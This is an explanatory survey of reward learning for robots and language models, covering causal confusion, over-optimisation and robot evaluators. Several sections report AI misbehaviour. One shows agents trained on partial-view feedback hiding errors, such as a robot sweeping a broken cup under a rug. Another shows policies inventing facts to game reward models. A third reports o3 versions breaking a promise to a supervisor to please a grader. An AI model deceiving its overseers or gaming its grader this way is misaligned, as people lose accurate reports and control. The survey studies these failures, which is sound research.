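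The rug example shows how much these measures can differ. If w is 0.98 and beta is 1, the owner very slightly prefers to cross and takes route B 49% of the time. A small habit raises this to 51%, and the learner infers that w is 1.02. This estimate is off by only 0.04, but it reverses the ranking of the two routes, so Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the largest possible. Taking the wrong route lowers the owner's reward by only 0.04, so in this room the error in w reflects the loss better than the distance does. A small error in w is less reassuring if the robot will work elsewhere, since Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a new environment can amplify small errors in a reward.

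### When a feature is missing

A learner can understand the teacher perfectly and still be unable to represent something the teacher cares about. Suppose the room has a third route that takes 9 steps and, like the 6-step route, avoids the rug. The owner takes it because a dog is asleep beside the shorter one, but the robot measures only steps and rug cells. No value of w can explain the choice of 9 steps over 6.

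A Bayesian learner does not detect this on its own, because it only compares how well its candidates fit. With beta = 1 and w = 0, 1 and 3 equally likely at first, their probabilities become 0.08, 0.32 and 0.61. The robot is now fairly confident that the owner cares about the rug, because of a walk that had nothing to do with the rug.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot should also judge how well its candidates explain what the person did, and learn less when none does so well. A simple version treats beta as unknown. If beta is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the 9-step walk lowers the robot's probability that beta is 1 to 0.07, and its beliefs about w hardly move, to 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. If the owner had taken the 6-step route, which fits the candidates well, the beliefs would have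 moved to 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50. The robot can therefore ignore the walks it cannot explain and still learn from the others. The paper applies the idea to a seven-joint robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

Low confidence does not show what is wrong. The owner may care about something the robot cannot measure, or may have been careless, so the sensible next step is to ask the owner. The method also fails to detect a missing feature when it coincides with a known one. If the dog sleeps on the rug, the owner takes the 6-step route and a high w explains the walk perfectly.

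### Teachers who see only part of what happens

People can judge only what they see or infer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects learning from comparisons. In its opening example, a software agent hits an error while installing a program. In one version the log shows the error, and in the other the agent has hidden it. A person who reads only the logs prefers the version with the hidden error.

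The same thing can happen with a household robot that has broken a cup. Leaving the pieces in view has a true reward of −5, and sweeping them under the rug has a true reward of −7, because someone may step on them. An owner who sees a clean floor thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing broke, which has a reward of 0, and a 10% chance that there are pieces under the rug. The owner's expected reward for a clean floor is therefore 0.1 · (−7) = −0.7. With beta = 1, the owner prefers a clean floor to visible pieces 99% of the time. A learner that assumes the owner saw everything infers that hiding the pieces is 4.3 units better than leaving them in view, though it is 2 units worse.

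The owner has made no mistake in reasoning. Lang and colleagues show that training on such answers pushes an agent towards whatever people believe is good. If the resulting policy is not truly optimal, it must make people overestimate how well it is doing, give up some true reward to make a good impression, or both. For example, a robot might take a longer route so that the owner sees it carrying an intact cup.

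The learner can correct for this if it knows what the owner saw and believed. From the 4.3-unit difference, it can calculate that the clean floor seemed worth −0.7 to the owner, then divide by 0.1 to recover the true −7. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed belief. If the learner thinks the owner suspected hidden pieces with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, it gets −3.5, and hiding the pieces again looks better than leaving them in view. Where possible, giving the owner a better view is safer than guessing what they believed.

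### Teachers who change as they teach

Most methods treat the teacher as fixed, but people change how they teach in response to the robot. Their standards may also rise, as when the owner came to expect the robot to avoid the rug.

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and compared when each robot actually learned with when it seemed to. People relied mostly on a robot's behaviour to judge whether it was learning. In several studies the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness made it seem to be adapting. In response, its teachers changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing.

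A learner that took those exaggerated movements literally would infer an exaggerated reward. Problems also arise when the teacher's picture of the learner is wrong. Some robots update only once, after the whole session, so teachers cannot see what their demonstrations have taught and have no reason to vary them. In one such system, based on inverse reinforcement learning, the data was limited and less robust. Even when a robot learns continuously, its teacher may not notice until the change is large enough to see, and may meanwhile repeat or exaggerate a lesson the robot has already learned.

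The review is preliminary by its own account. Its studies all come from the reference list of a single earlier work, and it did not test whether matching the robot's visible progress to its real progress improves the learned reward. As an easy precaution, the review suggests showing people when the robot has updated and what it has learned so far.

A robot can also change what its teacher wants, or seems to want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they love the products. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that an agent might steer its teacher towards feedback that is easier to satisfy. To detect this, the learner needs evidence of what the person wanted before the robot influenced them.

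### People without a fixed reward

All these methods assume that there is a true reward to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges this assumption, arguing that people may hold values they cannot measure on one scale and may construct a preference only when somebody asks for it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

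Fitting a reward can hide preferences that form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers a quiet flat to a sunny one, the sunny one to a large one, and the large one to the quiet one, each 70% of the time. No reward can reproduce this cycle. The best fit under the Bradley-Terry model gives all three flats the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. The learner would conclude that the person does not care which flat they get, although they have a clear preference in each comparison.

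Some options are also hard to compare. A person torn between a job abroad and one near an ailing parent would probably still be torn if the job abroad paid £100 more. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have settled it. An "about equal" button records both states the same way, so a robot may treat a difficult decision as one it can safely make at random.

A reward can still usefully summarize what a person wants in one task. An owner may have no general rule for trading off comfort, tidiness and time, but still make fairly consistent choices about how far a robot should walk to avoid a particular rug. The robot can check this by repeating a few questions in a different order and testing whether a single reward predicts the answers. If it does, the robot can use that reward for decisions about the rug, but not for unrelated ones such as which job the owner should take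 next.

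## When a reward that fits the data misleads the agent

A learned reward can mislead an agent even when people answer every question honestly and accurately. One reason is causal confusion, where the reward depends on something that merely coincided with what people wanted. Another is over-optimisation, where the reward is roughly right for familiar behaviour, but the agent maximises it so far that it exploits the reward's errors. The two often occur together, because rewarding the wrong thing does little harm until the agent reaches situations where it no longer coincides with what people wanted.

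### Learning the wrong cause

Suppose a robot is learning to feed a patient, and x is how many centimetres the spoon is in front of the mouth. The true reward is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. In nearly all the recorded attempts the spoon stays in front of the face, where x is positive and −x is the same as −|x|. A reward model that has learned −x therefore predicts nearly every comparison between attempts correctly. But the learned reward is 0 at the mouth and 10 when the spoon is 10 cm behind it, so the robot moves the spoon past the patient's head.

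*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports learned rewards that fit the data but misled the agent in two of three simulated tasks, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. For each task, a program that knew the true reward judged 52,326 comparisons between trajectories. The team fitted a neural network to these judgments and tested it on comparisons from new trajectories. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

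| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task). The agent had optimised the reward it was given, so the learning algorithm did not cause the failure.

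In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Faster movement had coincided with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. Suppose that weight is 0.01 per unit of speed. At a speed of 10, it adds only 0.1 to the reward, which rarely changes the result of a comparison, but at a speed of 1,000 it adds 10 and outweighs everything else.

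Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, from the network's input helped a lot in the reaching task. It did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading measurement was the spoon's position, which the robot needs. A larger network did not reliably help.

Leaving a relevant measurement out of the reward model's inputs also misled the agent. In a separate feeding test, when the inputs did not include the food, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. When the inputs included the food, it succeeded 97% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

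### Asking for reasons

If every comparison shows a large red cube and a small blue one, it is impossible to tell from the answers whether the teacher cares about size or colour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the teacher also give a short reason, such as "the cube is larger".

Their method, ReCouPLe, trains a network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, phi. A fixed language model turns the task description into a list theta and the reason into a list psi. The reward is phi · theta. The method then splits phi into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part that doesn't:

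phi_reason = [(phi · psi) / (psi · psi)] · psi, phi_rest = phi − phi_reason.

The stated reason and the rest of the trajectory each contribute a share of the reward. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the reason's share, so that the stated reason has to explain the choice. A second loss, (rest of A − rest of B)², pushes the remaining shares of the two trajectories towards equality. A third loss keeps the reason's share from making up nearly the whole reward.

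For example, let theta be (1, 1) and psi be (1, 0). Suppose picking up the large red box gives phi = (2, 3) and picking up the small blue one gives (1, 0), where the second number is 3 for red and 0 for blue. The rewards are 5 and 1, which fits the person's choice. If the colours swap, the large box gets 2 + 0 = 2 and the small one gets 1 + 3 = 4, so the robot picks the wrong box. The second loss is (3 − 0)² = 9 on the original pair, and training reduces it by shrinking the effect of colour. Once that effect is gone, the large box's reward is higher by 1 whichever colour it is.

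The team tested this by pairing a colour with the right behaviour during training and then swapping the colours. In the first two tests below, a simulated arm handles the larger of two cubes. In the other two, the background colour is the misleading cue and the reward model sees only images.

| Test after the swap | Accuracy with comparisons only | Accuracy with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the larger cube | 60% | 82% |
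| Placing the larger cube | 82% | 94% |
| Pushing an object | 37% | 79% |
| Pushing an object, with a wall | 23% | 90% |

The ordinary model's accuracy of 23% is far worse than guessing, which shows how heavily it relied on the background. Reasons did not always help, though. When the team trained on four cube tasks at once, accuracy on pulling the larger cube was 86% with reasons and 91% without them. The results with reasons also come from two versions of the method. The strict version described above did better with the cubes, where size was the only reason. A looser version, which only requires the reason to explain more of the choice than everything else does, did better with the backgrounds, where the reasons varied.

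Giving a reason takes longer than clicking on a video, but not every comparison needs one. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy on picking up the larger cube was still 78%. A bigger concern is that a program generated all the choices and reasons, so the reasons were always relevant. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy. If a person cares about both size and fragility but mentions only size, the strict version would learn to ignore fragility.

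### Why selection finds errors

Over-optimisation can occur even if the reward model has no particular wrong cause in mind, so to speak, and simply makes errors. Suppose a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the best. The true reward of an answer has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward adds an independent error with the same distribution. If both are bell-shaped, half of the winner's learned reward is luck on average:

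expected true reward = learned reward · Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(error)].

Errors of this kind waste effort, but more selection still improves the true reward. Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a learned reward of 10 but a true reward of −5. The table gives the average rewards of the winning answer.

| Answers to choose from | Learned, ordinary errors | True, ordinary errors | Learned, rare large errors too | True, rare large errors too |
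|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −2.3 |

When an agent picks the answer with the highest learned reward from 10 candidates, they rarely include one that the learned reward greatly overrates. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance of at least one, and the agent will always pick such an answer if it is there. The learned reward of the chosen answer keeps rising as candidates are added, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

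Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the comparisons used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

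They measured how far the policy had drifted from its starting point by the KL divergence, the average of log(p_new / p_start) over the new policy's answers. For the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 when n is 100. If d is the square root of this number, the gold reward followed

best of n: R = d · (a − b · d), reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), at a height of a²/(4b), so halving b doubles the largest gain and, because the drift is d², quadruples the drift at which it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller b. The team fitted the first formula with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

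Methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

### Current reward models

Recent reward models still have exploitable errors. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small language models from the Qwen and Llama families against reward models from the same two families, and used two stronger reward models as the gold standard. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing, and the team attributes this to a penalty on drift.

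What the policies learned depended on the reward model's weaknesses. Neither reward model could distinguish true answers from false ones, but the Qwen one gave higher scores to confident detail. Policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, towns and companies in 97–100% of tests, a modest increase from 83–95% before this training. The change was much larger with the Llama reward model, which gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent. The share of ordinary factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one policy and from 21% to 98% for the other. Typically, the policy explained how to look up the answer instead.

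More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, for a simplified model with bell-shaped rewards, that

gain in true reward ≤ sigma · sqrt(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where sigma is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed drift, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The best the policy can do is pick the top answer among those it has evidence about, and the maximum of many random draws grows very slowly. If p is 0.1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37%.

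In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the agent's new behaviour, as Christiano's team did with Atari. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the final reward. Going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two.

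Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with simulated labels. With one round, the gold reward fell below zero when the policy drifted far, but with four it stayed positive. Gains faded after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained. Keeping the labels from every round worked best, though training the reward model takes more compute each round. Restarting the policy from its original version each time was safest, but this discards the previous round's training. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

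Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid collecting new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers are more likely under the current policy. This improved the final policy in tests on summaries and chatbot replies. However, reweighting cannot provide evidence about answers that nobody has compared.

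Limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point takes fewer resources. The usual method subtracts lambda · log(p_new / p_start) from the reward of each answer, where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new and starting models give that answer, and lambda sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at a given amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When Tien and colleagues used a second network to penalise robots for leaving the training data, the robots exploited that penalty too, and performance got even worse.

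*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses an ensemble of several reward models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and a strange one 6, 5 and −2. The strange answer has the higher average (3 against 2) but the lower minimum (−2 against 1.8), so an agent that uses the minimum picks the ordinary answer. The agent would also reject an excellent answer that one model wrongly scored low, and it would get no warning when all three models make the same mistake.

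Ensembles also require running every model on every answer. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, when the reward models were small, averaging those from all rounds brought no significant gain over using the latest one. With larger reward models, ensembles came close to the results of retraining on all the labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an uncertainty estimate that takes less compute. It measures how closely a new answer resembles the training data inside a single reward model, but an unfamiliar answer may still be good.

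Wang and colleagues also tried random audits, which replace the learned reward with the gold reward for some answers and impose a penalty if the learned reward was much too high. With the expected penalty held constant, auditing 20% of answers with mild penalties worked better than auditing 2% with severe ones. Frequent audits are expensive if people have to do them.

### Learning to please the grader

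A capable model may also learn that something is grading it and aim for a good grade. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to distinguish the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader.

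Researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. If the model follows the leadership, the first copy should be more honest, and if it follows the grader, the second should be. They used training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise the test and act accordingly.

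One study examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

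The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. Later versions also followed the grader's preference more often when the conflict was about harmless coding style, on average over 14 sets of tasks. Behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

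This is good evidence about one training run, but it may not hold for others. Most of the tasks were short coding problems, and on two of the four main sets the rise was smaller and less certain. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The method took a lot of adjustment, so finding nothing in a new model could be due to either the model or the documents. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, so the study does not directly test reward models learned from people.

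Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic that a more recent model, Claude Fable 5, internally distinguished between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit, and increasingly so as training went on.

### Testing a learned reward before using it

The easiest test is to hold back some comparisons and check whether the reward model predicts them. This can expose a model that has only memorised its training data, but it misses errors on behaviour that the comparisons don't include. In Tien and colleagues' tests with imperfect answers, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy even led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Swapping a cue that the model may be relying on, as Hwang and colleagues did with colour, makes the test much harder to pass by accident, but only for cues that somebody has thought of.

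A second test measures the distance between two reward functions. EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first removes differences due to potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation rho between the two rewards over a chosen set of steps:

distance = sqrt((1 − rho) / 2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones, but it depends heavily on the steps chosen for the comparison. In the feeding example, the distance between −x and −|x| is 0 if the spoon is always in front of the mouth, 0.71 if it is equally often in front and behind, and 1 if it is always behind. Tien and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Rewards learned from imperfect answers were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect answers when measured on the training data, but further from it when measured on the behaviour the agents went on to produce.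 Using EPIC this way also requires the true reward, which is available in a simulation but not for a real owner.

The most realistic test is to train a fresh agent on the finished reward and watch what it does. This test exposed the spinning arm and the errors that Ibarz's team found in three Atari games. It requires a full training run, and its result can mislead. An agent may behave well only because it has not searched hard enough to find an error that a stronger agent would exploit, or it may behave badly even though the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

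When a fresh agent trained on the learned reward behaves badly, the designer can check whether the reward is at fault by comparing the agent's score under that reward with the score of a known good attempt. If the bad behaviour scores higher, as it did in all three of Tien and colleagues' tasks, the reward is wrong, and a person's comparison of the two attempts is a useful new label. The fresh agent should train at least as long as the one that will be deployed, in surroundings different from the original ones, and people should see enough of its behaviour to judge it.

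## Reward models shared across many tasks

With the methods described so far, people mostly teach one task at a time and start again for each new one. A household robot may get hundreds of different instructions, and few owners would answer even 15 questions about each. Researchers have therefore trained general evaluators that take a video of a robot and a written instruction, and score how well the robot followed the instruction. ReWiND, which created its own examples of failure by playing videos backwards, is one such evaluator. Most of these evaluators build on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and has already been trained on a huge amount of both.

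The rewards these evaluators return don't all measure the same thing. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what their output measures. Suppose a robot is lifting a cup onto a shelf when the cup slips and lands unbroken on the table.

| Output | Question | When the cup slips |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Is the task done? | Stays at 0 |
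| Progress | How far along is it? | Falls, say from 0.6 to 0.1 |
| Comparison | Which attempt is better? | Ranks below an attempt that still has the cup |
| Expected return | How much reward is still to come? | Depends on what the robot does next |

If finishing earns a reward of 1, the expected return after the slip is 0.9 for a robot that recovers 90% of the time and 0.3 for one that recovers 30% of the time, even though the scenes look identical. An alarm based on expected return might therefore not go off when a capable robot drops the cup, while one based on progress should. The survey groups expected return with other measures that depend on how the attempt unfolds, such as the time left. Its fifth family combines several kinds of output.

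### How Robometer learns

Robometer, released in March 2026, belongs to that fifth family. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) designed it to use failed attempts, which earlier models mostly left out. In a successful demonstration, elapsed time is a rough label for progress, so the sixth of eight frames gets 6/8 = 0.75. A failed attempt has no such label, because progress may rise and fall several times before the attempt ends. But it is still worse than a successful attempt at the same task, so the two can be labeled as a comparison.

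The training set has about 1.06 million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. By the team's own breakdown, about 140,000 come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated. Software builds the comparisons in three ways:

1. Two attempts at the same task. An expert's attempt beats a failed one, and if people have scored the attempts, the higher score wins.
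2. Two different tasks. Given a video of a robot opening a drawer, a video of one folding a towel and the instruction "fold the towel", the towel video wins. The drawer video gets a progress label of zero throughout.
3. One video and a rewound copy. The software makes and labels the copy as ReWiND does, and the original wins.

Every video supplies eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue to quality. Training minimises

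loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss.

The preference loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the better video. The progress loss divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins and compares the predicted progress in each frame with its label. The success loss trains the model to output 1 at the last frame of a successful demonstration and 0 at every earlier frame.

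Robometer computes P from both videos together, as a separate output, whereas the Bradley-Terry method computes a reward for each video separately and compares the two rewards. Training Robometer on comparisons can therefore improve its progress score only through the parts of the network that the outputs share.

Adding comparisons between videos improved the model's rankings. The team tested how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts recorded in new places, some of them made by kinds of robot that were not in the training data. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.31 for a model trained only on progress, 0.54 with comparisons between successful videos added, and 0.64 with failures added as well.

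The team used reinforcement learning on a real robot arm to adjust a pretrained policy that succeeded 20% of the time. Success rose to 85% within 45 minutes with Robometer's scores as the reward, and to 55% with scores from RoboReward, a rival model. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not raise it. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot handled the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

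### An AI model in place of the judge

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) introduces models that give each attempt a single grade from 1 to 5 when it ends. The team also had too few examples of failure, and made more by pairing existing videos with new instructions. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a language model might write "put the pepper on the shelf" (partly done) or "clean the pot" (not done at all). The team also cut successful videos short. A vision-language model then checked the new examples and rejected those whose grade did not fit. Leaving out all these artificial failures raised the average error of the smaller of the two RoboReward models from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

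People still do a lot of the work behind both models. They operate robots to record demonstrations, write instructions, and score some real failures from 0 to 100. They also checked every example in RoboReward's test set. But hardly anyone compares two videos any more, and nothing in this data shows what a particular owner wants. If two robots fetch a cup and one walks over the rug, both have completed the task. The owner can mention the rug in the instruction, but that only helps if the model takes that part into account.

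A reward model can score thousands of attempts at any hour, on tasks that nobody has labelled. Lee and colleagues measured how much worse a real robot arm learns when a model, rather than a person, judges success. Before training, the arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel 5% of the time and opened a drawer 10% of the time. After training with a person judging success, the rates were 75% and 90%. With the larger RoboReward model, they were 50% and 80%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model that Google built for robotics, they were 10% and 45%.

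AI judges also give contradictory ratings. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score items such as robot attempts from 1 to 5, and also choose between pairs of them. In 20% of pairs, the item with the higher score lost the direct comparison. The comparisons agreed better with human experts, so the team changed the scores to fit them. If A scored 4 and B scored 2 but B won the comparison, both scores become 3. This removes the contradiction from the training data, but it can't correct a wrong comparison.

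### What 27 evaluators get right

The survey also tested 27 evaluators, including Robometer, RoboReward and general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked each moment when a robot completed or undid part of a task, so the true progress could fall as well as rise.

The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well. For GPT-6.1 Sol and two others, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete at least three-quarters of the time, compared with under half the time for a random choice. Keeping only the tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest roughly doubled the share that were fully complete.

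They were much worse at following what happened during an attempt. The table uses the survey's results for one-second steps to show how many of every 100 losses of progress each evaluator would catch, and how many false alarms it would raise. Robo-Dopamine is a specialised model that compares the scene before and after a movement.

| Evaluator | Losses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (4B) | 4 | 17 |
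| Robometer | 26 | 119 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two frames at a time | 36 | 73 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B), several cameras | 55 | 205 |

Wrong placements were especially hard to catch because, unlike a dropped object, an object in the wrong bowl looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the bowl against the instruction. No specialised evaluator caught more than half of the losses from wrong placements. Some also gave a lot of credit to attempts that made the right motions but didn't achieve the result. For three evaluators, at least half of the failed attempts of these two kinds scored as high as a typical completed attempt, but few did with Robometer.

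More than a third of the single camera views also showed too little to judge the task fully, and none of the evaluators had a way to report this. When the view showed nothing relevant, most of the evaluators that compared two frames still reported progress. Extra cameras helped models built to take several views, but a robot with one camera needs an evaluator that can report when the view is insufficient.

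### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Value-order correlation, a common test, would have hidden most of these problems. It measures how closely an evaluator's score rises with time in videos of successful attempts. The survey included a control that outputs only the share of time elapsed, without using the video. This control gets a perfect 1 because the test compares scores with elapsed time.

When evaluators are scored by how well their progress estimates correlate with time, an accurate evaluator can score lower than one that only reports elapsed time. Suppose a robot finishes half its task, pauses for two frames, and then finishes the rest, so that its true progress over five frames is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. An evaluator that reports these values has a correlation of 0.89 with time. RoboReward scored 0.81, higher than most of the specialised models, even though it caught only 4 losses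 in 100.

Robometer's training results fit this pattern. Adding comparisons and failures to the training data raised the ranking measure from 0.31 to 0.64, but raised the correlation with time only from 0.93 to 0.94. Many evaluators learn from labels based on elapsed time, so testing them against elapsed time mostly shows whether they learned those labels.

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, instead label the moments when progress stalls, falls or recovers. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators marked these moments independently, and a third party reviewed the disagreements. On one set of 8,146 recordings, the two agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time. Nobody has to say how much progress a dropped cup represents, only that it is less than before the drop and less than after the recovery. The loss for such a moment is

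max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)²,

where each p is a predicted progress score and m is a margin. If the scores before the drop and after the recovery are 0.6 and 0.7 and m is 0.1, a score of 0.65 for the dropped cup gives a loss of 0.0225, and the loss reaches zero once that score falls to 0.5.

After 30 minutes of training on real robots, Event2Reward led to 60% success on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 38% for Robometer. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90% and 82%. Nie and colleagues first adapted their model to recordings of each task, so the results do not show how well it would work on a new task.

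### Opening the wrong drawer

Training a robot on a score that overlooks mistakes can encourage those mistakes. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three evaluators, including ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine, with human judgements of real robots. On tasks that involved picking and placing objects, each evaluator ranked 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. On tool-use tasks, this fell to between 52% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one video, the robot was instructed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. All three scores kept rising even though the lid hit the bowl.

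Describing typical failures in words did not significantly improve the third evaluator, which used GPT-5. Showing it videos of real failures improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding moment-by-moment scores for those failures improved accuracy by about 10%, even on the hardest tasks.

Tian and colleagues did not train robots on these scores, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *CriticHack*. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and they counted how often it failed by opening the upper one instead. They trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a real arm.

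| Reward used for training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the task | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An engineer who looked only at the success rate would think training on Robometer had worked. Testing the reward model in advance would not have helped much either. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most failures were obvious, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

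Successes and wrong-drawer mistakes both became more common because both scored higher than the robot's usual attempt. With a penalty of strength lambda on drifting from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the frequency of each attempt by exp(score / lambda), then rescales so the frequencies sum to 1. Average scores were 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for the wrong drawer, which leaves an average of about 0.18 for all other failures. If every attempt gets the average score of its kind and lambda is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, close to what happened. A mistake can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than a success.

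The team addressed this in simulation by putting every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place after each attempt, then rendering the images again and scoring those. Opening the upper drawer then looked the same as doing nothing. The final rate of opening the wrong drawer was 16.0% in simulation and 10.8% on the real arm, and success was about as high as when the simulator's own record supplied the reward. This method is harder to use when a robot practises in a real kitchen, because its video can't be altered as easily.

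### Selecting, monitoring and training

Shared reward models are best supported for choosing between finished attempts, because this only requires ranking the attempts correctly. Policies that imitated recordings selected by Robometer succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those that used the best alternative selection method. Filtering still leaves plenty of bad data, though. For example, if a fifth of all attempts complete the task and the top-ranked tenth has twice that share, 60% of the attempts in that tenth still don't complete it.

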